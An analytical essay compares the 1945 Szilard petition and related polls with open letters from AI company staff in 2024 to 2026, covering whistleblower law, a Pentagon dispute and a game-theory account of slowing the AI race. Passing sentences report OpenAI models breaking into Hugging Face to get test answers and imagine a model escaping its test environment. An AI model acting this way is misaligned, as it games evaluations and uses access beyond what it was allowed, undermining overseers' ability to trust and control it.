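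This is a good argument for signing, but it makes a signature weaker evidence that the signer had strong doubts about the bomb. Szilard was telling his colleagues that they would risk little by signing, and that by staying silent they would resemble people they despised. Someone with only mild doubts might have signed to avoid that comparison.

Mitchell (2025), in *On July 4, 1945*, calls Szilard's letter the strongest of the few real attempts to stop Truman from using the bomb on Japanese cities. But Szilard wrote that the petition had only a small chance of influencing events, and that it mattered for a large number of scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record". People can sign a petition so that they can later say they objected, even if they don't think they can change the decision.

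Szilard described the petition as based on "purely moral considerations", but his drafts show that this was partly a choice about presentation. In one, he wrote that many signers no doubt also opposed using the bomb on grounds of expediency, by which he meant American interests. He feared an arms race with Russia and expected that within ten years other countries might have bombs weighing less than a ton that could each destroy 10 to 20 square miles of a city. He left these arguments out because he thought they needed a longer analysis than a petition allowed. We therefore can't tell from a signature whether the person was more troubled by Japanese deaths or by the danger to American cities such as Chicago.

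### Who signed in Chicago

The 70 signers ranged from the physicist Eugene Wigner and an assistant director of the laboratory, Walter Bartky, to research assistants and a technician. Eleven had "junior" in their job titles, about a dozen worked in biology or health, and ten were women. At least two were soldiers whom the Army had assigned to the laboratory. They probably took a greater risk than the civilians, because the Army could post them elsewhere.

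Only two of the Franck Report's seven signers, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, are on the list. James Franck isn't, although a letter from that month says he seemed to agree with Szilard. The absence of the other five doesn't show that they had come to support a surprise attack.

Met Lab scientists had readily signed a less contentious letter five weeks before the final petition. On 11 June, 19 of them, including Szilard and Franck, asked the Secretary of War to add the chemist Harold Urey to the government's panel of scientific advisers. Only eight of the 19 went on to sign the petition. The other 11 may have disagreed with it, feared trouble or thought it useless.

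### Oak Ridge

Wigner took Szilard's petition to the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, where scientists used it as a starting point for their own petitions. Eighteen of them wrote on 13 July that they agreed with Szilard's petition in essence but wanted a different ending. They would accept the use of the bomb if Japan had been able to surrender on terms that allowed it to develop peacefully, America had given convincing warnings of a new weapon, and America's allies shared the responsibility.

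A larger group of 67 signed a shorter text. They wanted America to describe and demonstrate the bomb and give the Japanese time to consider surrendering before America used it "without restriction". They thought this would make the bomb more effective in the war and help prevent future wars.

| Petition | Signers | Main condition for using the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 17 July | 70 | Japan knows the detailed terms and refuses them |
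| Oak Ridge, 13 July | 18 | Acceptable terms, a warning of a new weapon, and allied agreement to share responsibility |
| Oak Ridge, the larger group | 67 | A description and demonstration, then time to surrender |

The three petitions had 155 signatures in total. Kirstein mentions two historians who gave that number for the Chicago petition alone, probably because they had added all three together. Gest, one of the 67, thought all the versions conveyed essentially the same message. But his group had asked for a demonstration, which Szilard did not request in any of his petitions, and had not asked for detailed surrender terms, which were Szilard's main condition. Someone who interviewed Gest about "the Szilard petition" in the 1980s could easily have attributed to him a position he hadn't signed.

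The counts at Oak Ridge are also an incomplete measure of support. Officers stopped the petition from circulating there because they thought it revealed that the bomb was nearly ready. According to an account Gest quotes, a colonel reprimanded Wigner while many more people were waiting to sign.

Some Oak Ridge staff opposed the petition. On 16 July, the day of the Trinity test, the chemist George Parker wrote to Compton in favour of using the bomb promptly and without warning. He expected it to win the war impressively and to "tame the present hard-booted Russian ego". He and a colleague, D. S. Ballantine, also signed a "counterpetition" to the laboratory's management. They complained that Szilard had endangered the project's security, and wrote that people with children in the forces shared their view. They expected later generations to regard the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

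In the summer of 1945 the counter-petition was the safer one to sign, because signing it meant agreeing with Groves and accusing a man he disliked. That makes it weaker evidence of what its signers believed. But Ballantine doesn't seem to have been only trying to please Groves. In September he signed another petition, which criticised Groves for publicly dismissing the danger that other countries would get the bomb.

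### Teller and Oppenheimer

Szilard turned to his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller at Los Alamos. The covering letter in *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (Szilard, 1945) is a form letter on which Szilard hadn't filled in Teller's name.

Teller declined Szilard's request. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He didn't think anyone could outlaw a single weapon. He thought the only hope was to convince people that another war would be fatal, and that for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He also thought the accident of having invented the bomb gave scientists no right to decide how the country should use it. He wanted to campaign only for lifting the secrecy.

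Teller added that if Szilard ever persuaded him, he would stop working rather than start protesting. In Hirschman's terms, Teller thought someone who found the work wrong should choose exit, whereas the petition's signers chose voice.

Teller later gave a different reason. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes him as saying Oppenheimer had argued that scientists had no business meddling in politics. He said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of "the right intention". In his 1945 letter, Teller doesn't mention Oppenheimer and presents the objections as his own. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who saw evidence that Teller and Oppenheimer had never disagreed about the petition.

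Both accounts could be partly true. Teller's point that scientists had no special right to a say is close to the argument he later attributed to Oppenheimer, so he may have been repeating what he had just heard. But the letter also contains arguments he could have made without Oppenheimer. Where the accounts conflict, the letter is more trustworthy, because by the time of the interview Teller had a reason to wish he had sided with Szilard.

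Historians disagree about whether Oppenheimer formally forbade the petition at Los Alamos. Gest found no sign of a ban and thinks Oppenheimer only dissuaded Teller, but either way the petition did not circulate there. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, heard about it and thought it was a good idea, though she believed the military had already made up its mind. The absence of Los Alamos signatures is weak evidence of what people there thought, because hardly anyone had the chance to sign.

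### The poll of 12 July

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the Met Lab under him, to find out what the scientists thought. Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some of their staff. Each person put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave these totals:

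| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way the military thinks will end the war soonest with the fewest American losses | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
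| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The published memo dates the poll to "Thursday, July 18", but July 18 was a Wednesday. July 12 was a Thursday, which fits Ptak's (2008) statement that Daniels held the poll before the Trinity test. Ptak adds that 150 of about 250 people answered. Daniels did not poll the Argonne Laboratory or the patent division.

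People have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. Nichols added the first two options and reported that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and found that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. Including the fourth brings the share who wanted some kind of demonstration to 83 per cent.

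All three sums are correct, and they differ because nobody defined a "military demonstration in Japan". Kirstein explains that the phrase could mean a limited attack on a military target, with few civilian deaths, but people often used it as a euphemism for bombing a city. In the second sense, Hiroshima was the demonstration and the three days before Nagasaki were the chance to surrender. The option contrasted the demonstration with "full use", so most of the voters probably had something smaller than that in mind. But Daniels collected only numbers, so nobody can tell how the 69 people understood the phrase.

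Two findings don't depend on what the phrase meant. Only 15 per cent wanted to leave the method entirely to military judgement, and only 13 per cent chose options that ruled out military use. A large majority would therefore have accepted full use of the bomb if Japan still refused to surrender.

### A ballot and a list of names

The poll gave people no reason to misstate their views, because nobody could reward or punish them for a number in an envelope, and their answers had no direct effect on anything they cared about except the decision itself. Because answering had no personal consequences, the poll also can't show how strongly they felt. The results depended, too, on the section chiefs, who chose whom to ask.

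The petition's signers put their names to a text that their superiors disliked, so they probably cared more than someone who wrote "3" in the poll. But Szilard was looking for people who agreed with him, and the signatures alone don't show how many people refused or never saw the text. Even if all 70 signers were among the 250 people polled, they made up only 28 per cent of that group. Szilard himself described the signers as a "substantial minority" in August 1945.

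In the poll, 127 people chose something other than giving the military a free hand. At most 70 of them signed the petition, so at least 57 who had privately told Daniels they wanted more restraint did not. Treating every missing signature as support for Groves would therefore have misjudged a large part of the laboratory.

The poll also suggests that most of the 70 signers meant the condition in the petition and would have accepted the bombing if Japan had refused detailed terms. Only 19 of the 150 voters ruled out military use. At that rate, about 32 of the 250 eligible people would have, which is less than half the number who signed the petition. This is a rough estimate, because some signers came from outside the group that Daniels polled.

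The poll can't tell us how many people supported the petition itself, because none of the five options mentioned publishing surrender terms.

### Two weeks in the chain of command

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels. On 19 July he gave Compton six unsigned copies and a separate envelope containing the signed sheets, which he asked to have opened only by someone authorised to open the President's mail. He wrote that he wanted to protect the signers' constitutional privilege. A receipt filed with his copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) lists it as from "67 scientists", the number he gave several times in 1945. The National Archives has nine signed sheets with 70 names.

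| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Szilard hands the petition to Compton |
| 24 July | Compton sends it to Nichols with the Oak Ridge papers and the poll |
| 25 July | Nichols sends it to Groves and recommends forwarding it to the President |
| 1 August | Groves's office delivers it to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War |
| 6 August | Hiroshima |

Nichols recommended forwarding the papers even though he opposed the petition. He thought this would make it easier to control scientists with political ideas and keep them to proper channels. He also assured Groves that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans, and that the better-informed scientists had not backed Szilard. Groves kept the papers for about a week.

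The only explanation from inside the War Department for not sending the petition to the White House is a May 1946 memorandum by Captain Gordon Arneson, who had been the Interim Committee's secretary. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, and that scientists had been able to give their views through the Scientific Panel. Officials therefore decided that forwarding the petition would serve "no useful purpose", particularly as the President was abroad. Truman was away for the Potsdam Conference from 6 July to 7 August.

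These are weak reasons. The panel had recommended using the bomb, and Truman's absence was not a real obstacle, because news of the Trinity test had reached him at Potsdam. Arneson also wrongly described the petition as urging that the bomb not be used in the war at all, so he had either not read it carefully or forgotten what it said.

Accounts differ on whether Stimson was in Washington by 1 August. The museum says he was still in Europe, but he was back according to both Kirstein and Gest's own notes. His assistant, George Harrison, put the papers in a secret file. Compton and Daniels wrote in 1948 that the papers had gone to the White House, but no evidence supports this. Gest found the envelope addressed to the President in the archives. Somebody had torn it open roughly, and it had no official receipt marks.

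Knebel and Bailey, in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, report that two objections apparently did reach Truman: a letter from O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project, and the dissent of Ralph Bard, the Navy's under secretary and a member of the Interim Committee, who wanted to warn Japan first. Bard also got an interview with Truman after resigning on 1 July. The 70 scientists lacked a senior official's direct access to the President and could not get their petition past the Army.

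### Keeping the petition secret

On 11 August, five days after Hiroshima, Szilard told an Army officer in Chicago that he would treat the petition as unclassified unless he heard otherwise within two days. He planned to publish the text without the signers' names. Within a week he had offered it to the journal *Science* and informed the White House, but on 25 August he telegraphed the editors that he could not release it.

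Groves had asked for the petition to be classified again. When Szilard asked why, he received a three-page letter stamped "Secret". Its author could only guess at Groves's reason, but supposed it was that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. In another letter, Nichols warned Szilard that the Espionage Act still applied even though the fighting had stopped.

The government declassified Szilard's own copy in July 1957 and, according to Gest, the petition itself in September 1958. The rest of the story came out in 1963, when Fletcher Knebel and Charles Bailey published the secret files in *Look* magazine after a two-year clearance process. The signers waited more than a decade for any public credit, and few can have signed hoping for it. But some outsiders knew of the petition earlier. In May 1946 an Army general referred to "some sixty scientists" in a letter to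 a pacifist leader.

### Reprisals, documented and inferred

On 4 July, the date on Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), Churchill's scientific adviser, about Cherwell's 1943 meeting with Szilard in Washington. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) reproduces the exchange. Groves wrote that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation" over security and that he was collecting all the facts about Szilard. If Szilard had given away secrets at the meeting, Groves could have had him charged under the Espionage Act.

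Cherwell's answer did not help Groves. Cherwell recalled that Szilard had mostly worried about an arms race, had refused to discuss a technical point because he now worked for the Americans, and had been security-conscious "to the point of brusqueness".

This exchange shows that Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard in July 1945, but not that the petition was the reason. Groves had distrusted Szilard for years and already had him under surveillance, and he may not yet have seen the draft petition, which was only a day old. The museum presents the letter to Cherwell as part of Groves's response after the bombings, but he wrote it a month before Hiroshima.

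The evidence about the other signers comes from two undated lists in the same archive file as the petition. The lists give the signers' jobs, classify people as "Important" or "Not Important", and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the signers' names with the petition, dates one list to late 1945 and the other to late 1946. He thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials compiled and used them for "administrative retaliation". An accompanying note from July 1947 says only that the list summarises what the Chicago files held on each signer.

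The lists prove that officials were keeping track of the signers a year or more after the war, but the retaliation is Dannen's inference. Kirstein, who studied the same file, found no evidence of a purge, though he regards the lists as part of a continuing intelligence operation. The termination dates are weak evidence of retaliation because many wartime scientists went back to universities in 1945 and 1946, so a list of any 70 people from the Met Lab would include a lot of departures. Stronger evidence would be an order to dismiss the signers, or data showing that they lost their jobs or clearances more often than similar colleagues who hadn't signed.

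The museum goes further and states that few signers could continue in weapons work, some because they couldn't get security clearance and others because they still objected to such work. It cites no source. If some signers avoided weapons work because they objected to it, that wasn't a punishment.

Signers could weigh only the consequences they could foresee. Szilard's covering letter had mentioned only displeasure, and nobody in July 1945 could have known about the lists that officials would later compile. But everyone at the Met Lab knew about the security officers, and Szilard evidently thought the names needed protection, since he sealed them in an envelope. Signers probably expected officials to hold the petition against them, and perhaps to make trouble over a future clearance. This was more than the Franck Report's signers had risked, because Compton had asked for their views, but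 much less than dismissal or prison.

### What the signers objected to

Nearly everyone who signed had helped make the bomb possible. The Met Lab had worked out how to produce the plutonium in the Nagasaki weapon. Gest's group at Oak Ridge had prepared radioactive barium for Los Alamos, where physicists used it to test how the bomb would detonate. One night in September 1944, Gest watched a crane lower a glowing barium source into an Army truck. The War Department later thanked him for work "essential to the production of the Atomic Bomb" in a certificate dated 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

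The petition does not suggest that the signers regretted this work. They wrote that until recently they had feared a German atomic attack, and that America's only defence might have been to retaliate in kind. Germany's defeat had ended that danger, so they now felt bound to speak. Joseph Rotblat had left the project seven months earlier because he had also concluded that there was no longer a German atomic threat. The signers stayed in their jobs and asked for conditions on the Army's use of the bomb.

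The signers even conceded that atomic attacks might be "an effective method of warfare". They objected that America could not justify such an attack until it had told Japan what surrender would mean, and that the first country to use the bomb would share responsibility for what followed. Someone could hold these views and still think it had been right to build the bomb. Many of the signers probably did, since the duty of restraint they described in the petition came from America's lead in atomic power, which they had spent the war creating.

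## Open letters from AI company staff

The scientists who signed Leo Szilard's petition in July 1945 stayed in their jobs and asked the government to limit what it did with their work. Since 2024, staff at AI companies have published several similar open letters. Anyone can read these letters and count the names, whereas hardly anyone outside the government could see Szilard's petition for more than a decade. It is harder to tell what each person risked or gave up by signing. The 13 people behind the first letter complained that their employers had silenced them. More than 1,300 people signed the latest one, and most of them came from two companies that officially endorsed it.

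### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had dropped the clause that threatened departing employees' vested shares. The signers wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. Until governments could oversee the companies properly, they argued, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". They made four requests of the companies:

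1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't punish critics through their vested shares.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

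Only seven of the letter's 13 signers gave their names, and six of them had already left the company they were criticising. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. This is fairly good evidence that they feared their employer, because the people with the most to lose were the ones who withheld their names. Signing is weaker evidence of what they thought about AI. The signers mentioned risks ranging from worsening inequality to human extinction, and someone could want the right to criticise without thinking extinction at all likely. Daniel Kokotajlo had already put most of his family's wealth at risk to keep that right, which is much better evidence of his sincerity than his signature.

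### Whistleblower protection since 2024

The signers complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that this was still largely true two years later. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. One federal act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports of lawbreaking.

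In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that protects employees who disclose a safety risk only if the risk is catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed the range of people who qualify. The law would probably not have protected an employee who predicted that OpenAI's models would break into Hugging Face, as they did in July 2026, because the models broke in to get the answers to a test.

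Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI company staff, who would need only a reasonable belief in the danger and would not have to show that anyone had broken a law. They could report the danger inside or outside the company, and an arbitration clause could not take away their right to go to court. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of the protections. All three were still proposals in late August.

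Other drafts could weaken California's protection for whistleblowers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by a Republican and a Democrat in the House to override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would also override state AI laws. Whether either would remove California's protection depends on the final wording.

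Employees have a reason to want legal protection and not just a company's promise. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a colleague who is thinking of objecting may well assume she was dismissed for it.

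### More warnings, each worth less

When the law protects people who give warnings, they risk less by speaking, so their warnings are weaker evidence that they are sincere. If a law had guaranteed Kokotajlo's shares, he could have refused OpenAI's contract for much weaker reasons.

Suppose that, without protection, ten employees a year warn the government about their company, and nine of them are sincere. After a new law makes this safe, 100 come forward each year, and 70 are sincere. The chance that a warning is sincere has fallen from 90 to 70 per cent, but the government now hears 70 sincere warnings a year instead of nine. It also has to deal with 30 insincere ones instead of one.

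That is a good exchange if investigators can check what they hear. If an employee reports that a model got out of its test environment in March, the event should have left records, and an investigator can look for them. The report may be true even if the employee wants revenge on a manager. But if an employee says only that the company's leaders are reckless, the investigator has little to check, so it matters much more whether the employee is sincere and well informed. Requiring a "specific" danger should encourage reports that investigators can check. Forecasts are harder to check, because no record yet exists of what next year's model will do.

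### We Will Not Be Divided

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their systems in classified operations, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Anthropic refused to allow its systems to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Staff at Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's main competitors, responded with an open letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided".

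The signers asked their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing both uses (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). They thought the government was playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", and they meant the letter to create "shared understanding" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

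The Decoder reported about 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on. By 28 February there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the total later reached nearly 1,000. The organisers confirmed that the signers were current employees but let them withhold their names from the public.

Despite the letter, OpenAI made its own deal hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Employees of rival companies then filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity. At Google, more than 560 employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers at DeepMind, asked the chief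 executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. Google was reportedly close to a deal at the time, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

Google's staff had some reason to think that protest was safe and could work. In 2018 thousands of them had objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract expire. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had also voiced support for Anthropic's position. OpenAI's signers had less reassurance, and their company soon did something close to what they had asked it not to do. A named signature from OpenAI is therefore probably better evidence of conviction than one from Google.

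The signers objected to two uses of AI by the armed forces and police, which they could do without thinking AI threatened humanity. The signers of Szilard's petition likewise objected to one way of using the bomb.

### Pacing the Frontier

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They added that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

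The signers wanted to be able to slow AI down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although many people thought they had. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) makes this mistake in its headline, and its first sentence says the signers urged the government to slow AI down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

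The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The signers included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter (Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied to CNN by the next day.

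OpenAI approved of the letter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had also helped shape the wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports. In Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he credits OpenAI researchers. The difference matters a little, because researchers can contribute to a text without representing their managers, but in either case the staff were not confronting their employer.

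#### How many of the staff signed

Andrew Trask compared the number of signers on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. His figures appear in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, from thezvi's newsletter.

| Employer | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
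| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

LinkedIn counts are rough and include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Google's percentage may be too high, because its signers came from across the company, including the cloud business, and Google employs far more than 10,219 people. Even if all 1,324 later signers had worked for these three employers, they would have been only 5 per cent of the staff. The organisers seem to have concentrated on well-known people, who signed at a much higher rate.

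The employer's attitude may have affected how many people signed. The military letter had 93 signers from OpenAI by 28 February, while the July letter, which OpenAI endorsed, had 350. At Google, which didn't endorse the July letter, almost three times as many people signed the military letter as the July one. The comparison is only suggestive, because the letters were about different things and the military letter had been open longer when its signers were counted.

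#### The case that a signature reveals little

Critics can argue that employees risk nothing by signing a letter that their chief executive has signed. An Anthropic employee who privately thought the danger was hype could sign to please colleagues. This is why the likelihood ratio was only 2 in the earlier example of a letter that the employer supports.

The companies, too, risked little by endorsing the letter. OpenAI also signed a Microsoft-led letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which no company can recall or slow down after release. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused tech companies of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). How a company responds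 to an actual proposed rule is better evidence of what it wants than its support for tools that nobody has built.

The wording was also easy to agree with. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the text "softpedaling". He thought the public would read "emerging risks" as hacking incidents, whereas many signers meant human extinction. Thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and sensible, because blunter language would have drawn fewer signatures. Szilard had also softened his petition to gain signatures.

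People with very different opinions signed the same text. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40 per cent. Dean Ball of OpenAI had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than the current one (thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Another OpenAI signer wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. A fourth signer, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. We can learn much more about their views from these comments than from their signatures, but only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a public comment.

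The list contains some evidence that people didn't sign to please their bosses. If management's approval had been enough, far more than a tenth of Anthropic's staff would have signed on the first day. The signers must have differed from their colleagues somehow, though perhaps only in how well they knew the organisers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous. People who wanted credit from their managers would have had little reason to sign anonymously. Some anonymous signers may have worried about future employers or online abuse.

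Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He suspects that people who look for hidden motives are partly afraid that the signers mean it. His account isn't conclusive, because he is vouching for friends who also signed, but he has heard them talk in private and the critics haven't.

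On 28 July, Jacob Coxon was also on the list, as one of 533 Anthropic employees. Six weeks later he resigned without his shares. His signature shows that he had publicly supported slowing down, at least as an option, before his resignation made him famous.

### Common knowledge

The letter's defenders can accept nearly all of this and reply that the letter was meant to create common knowledge, not to prove anybody's sincerity. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on the risk of extinction, was similarly meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took that risk seriously.

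A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose two companies would each slow down if they were sure the other would. The first learns from a friend that the second is willing, but the second doesn't know that the first is also willing or that the first has heard this. The second therefore expects the first to keep racing, and races. The first can foresee this, so it races as well, even though both wanted to slow down and the first knew that they did.

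A public letter can remove these doubts all at once, because everybody can read it and can see that everybody else can too. This works without anyone making a sacrifice. A sacrifice shows how strongly one person feels, but here people need to find out how many others will openly say the same thing, and more people will sign if they have little to lose by it.

Whether common knowledge is enough depends on what the companies want. The table gives one company's payoff for each combination of choices, in arbitrary units.

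| This company | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 2 | 1 |

Here the company gets its best payoff, 3, if both it and its rival slow down, and its worst, 0, if it slows down alone. Racing gives it 2 if the rival slows down and 1 if the rival races. If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is above one half. A letter that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore move the company from racing to slowing down, even though nobody gives up anything by signing it.

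If the 2 is changed to a 4, the company gains most by racing while its rival holds back. It then expects 3*p* + 1 from racing and only 3*p* from slowing down, so it races whatever *p* is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the AI race. If that is right, common knowledge won't slow the companies down, and the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 2 for racing, which a government could enforce by inspection, would reduce the 4 to 2 and the 1 to −1, making it better to slow down whatever the rival does. The signers asked for roughly this kind of tool, so their request makes sense even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

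In the first game, even a company that intends to race has a reason to claim that it will slow down, because it gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival slows down. Farrell and Rabin's question about why a speaker would want to be believed therefore gives more reason to doubt the executives' signatures than the others, because a research engineer doesn't decide whether a company races and has less to gain from deceiving a rival.

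Common knowledge may therefore matter more among the staff than between the companies. In 1945, Robert Wilson didn't think of leaving Los Alamos, partly because nobody around him was discussing it. An OpenAI researcher who read the list on 28 July learned that hundreds of colleagues, including the chief scientist, were willing to discuss slowing down, and that they all knew this about each other. Nanda, who had also signed the 2024 letter, was glad to see a consensus across the companies. Thezvi wrote that the letter made him more hopeful, partly because he hadn't known it could get so much support. Kokotajlo also became more optimistic, largely because of the letter. All three already wanted something like this, but they reported learning something about other people.

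Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects the assumption that a company can't stop alone. After the Hugging Face break-in, he argued that the situation was too dangerous for anyone to work on more capable models at a frontier company, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. In the table, this would make racing worth less than slowing down, whatever the rival does. Anyone who agrees with him doesn't need to wait for a letter or a treaty. Most of the signers kept working, so they presumably thought either that the danger was smaller than he described or that their own departure would achieve nothing.

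### The reaction in Washington

In August Senator Bernie Sanders used the letter to demand an immediate pause. He told Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that their top scientists had called for "a pause button". That fairly described what some signers wanted, but it was stronger than the letter's text, which was open to interpretation.

The administration opposed a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September drew support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. President Trump answered the next day that "negative forces" were raising concerns about things that wouldn't happen, as NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports. According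 to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Trump and his allies dismissed the industry's worries as overblown or self-serving, while Congress remained divided.

The warnings were easier to dismiss as self-serving because the employers had joined in. Coxon's resignation was harder to dismiss that way, and it may have had more effect. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the negotiations over the September Senate bill said his departure had largely motivated it. They were probably exaggerating, since one of the three senators had begun working on legislation before Coxon resigned. If his resignation did have more effect, the reason could also be his much larger audience, rather than senators considering what he gave up.

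### The staff letters and the 1945 petition

| | Szilard's petition, 1945 | A Right to Warn, 2024 | We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 70 | 13 | Nearly 1,000 | More than 1,300 |
| Anonymity | None, but Szilard sealed the names in an envelope | 6 of 13 | Some | 267 of the first 1,134 |
| Audience | The President | AI companies and the public | Leaders of Google and OpenAI, and the public | The US government and the public |
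| Demand | No atomic bombing unless Japan knew the terms and refused them | Freedom to criticise | No mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Tools for slowing down later |
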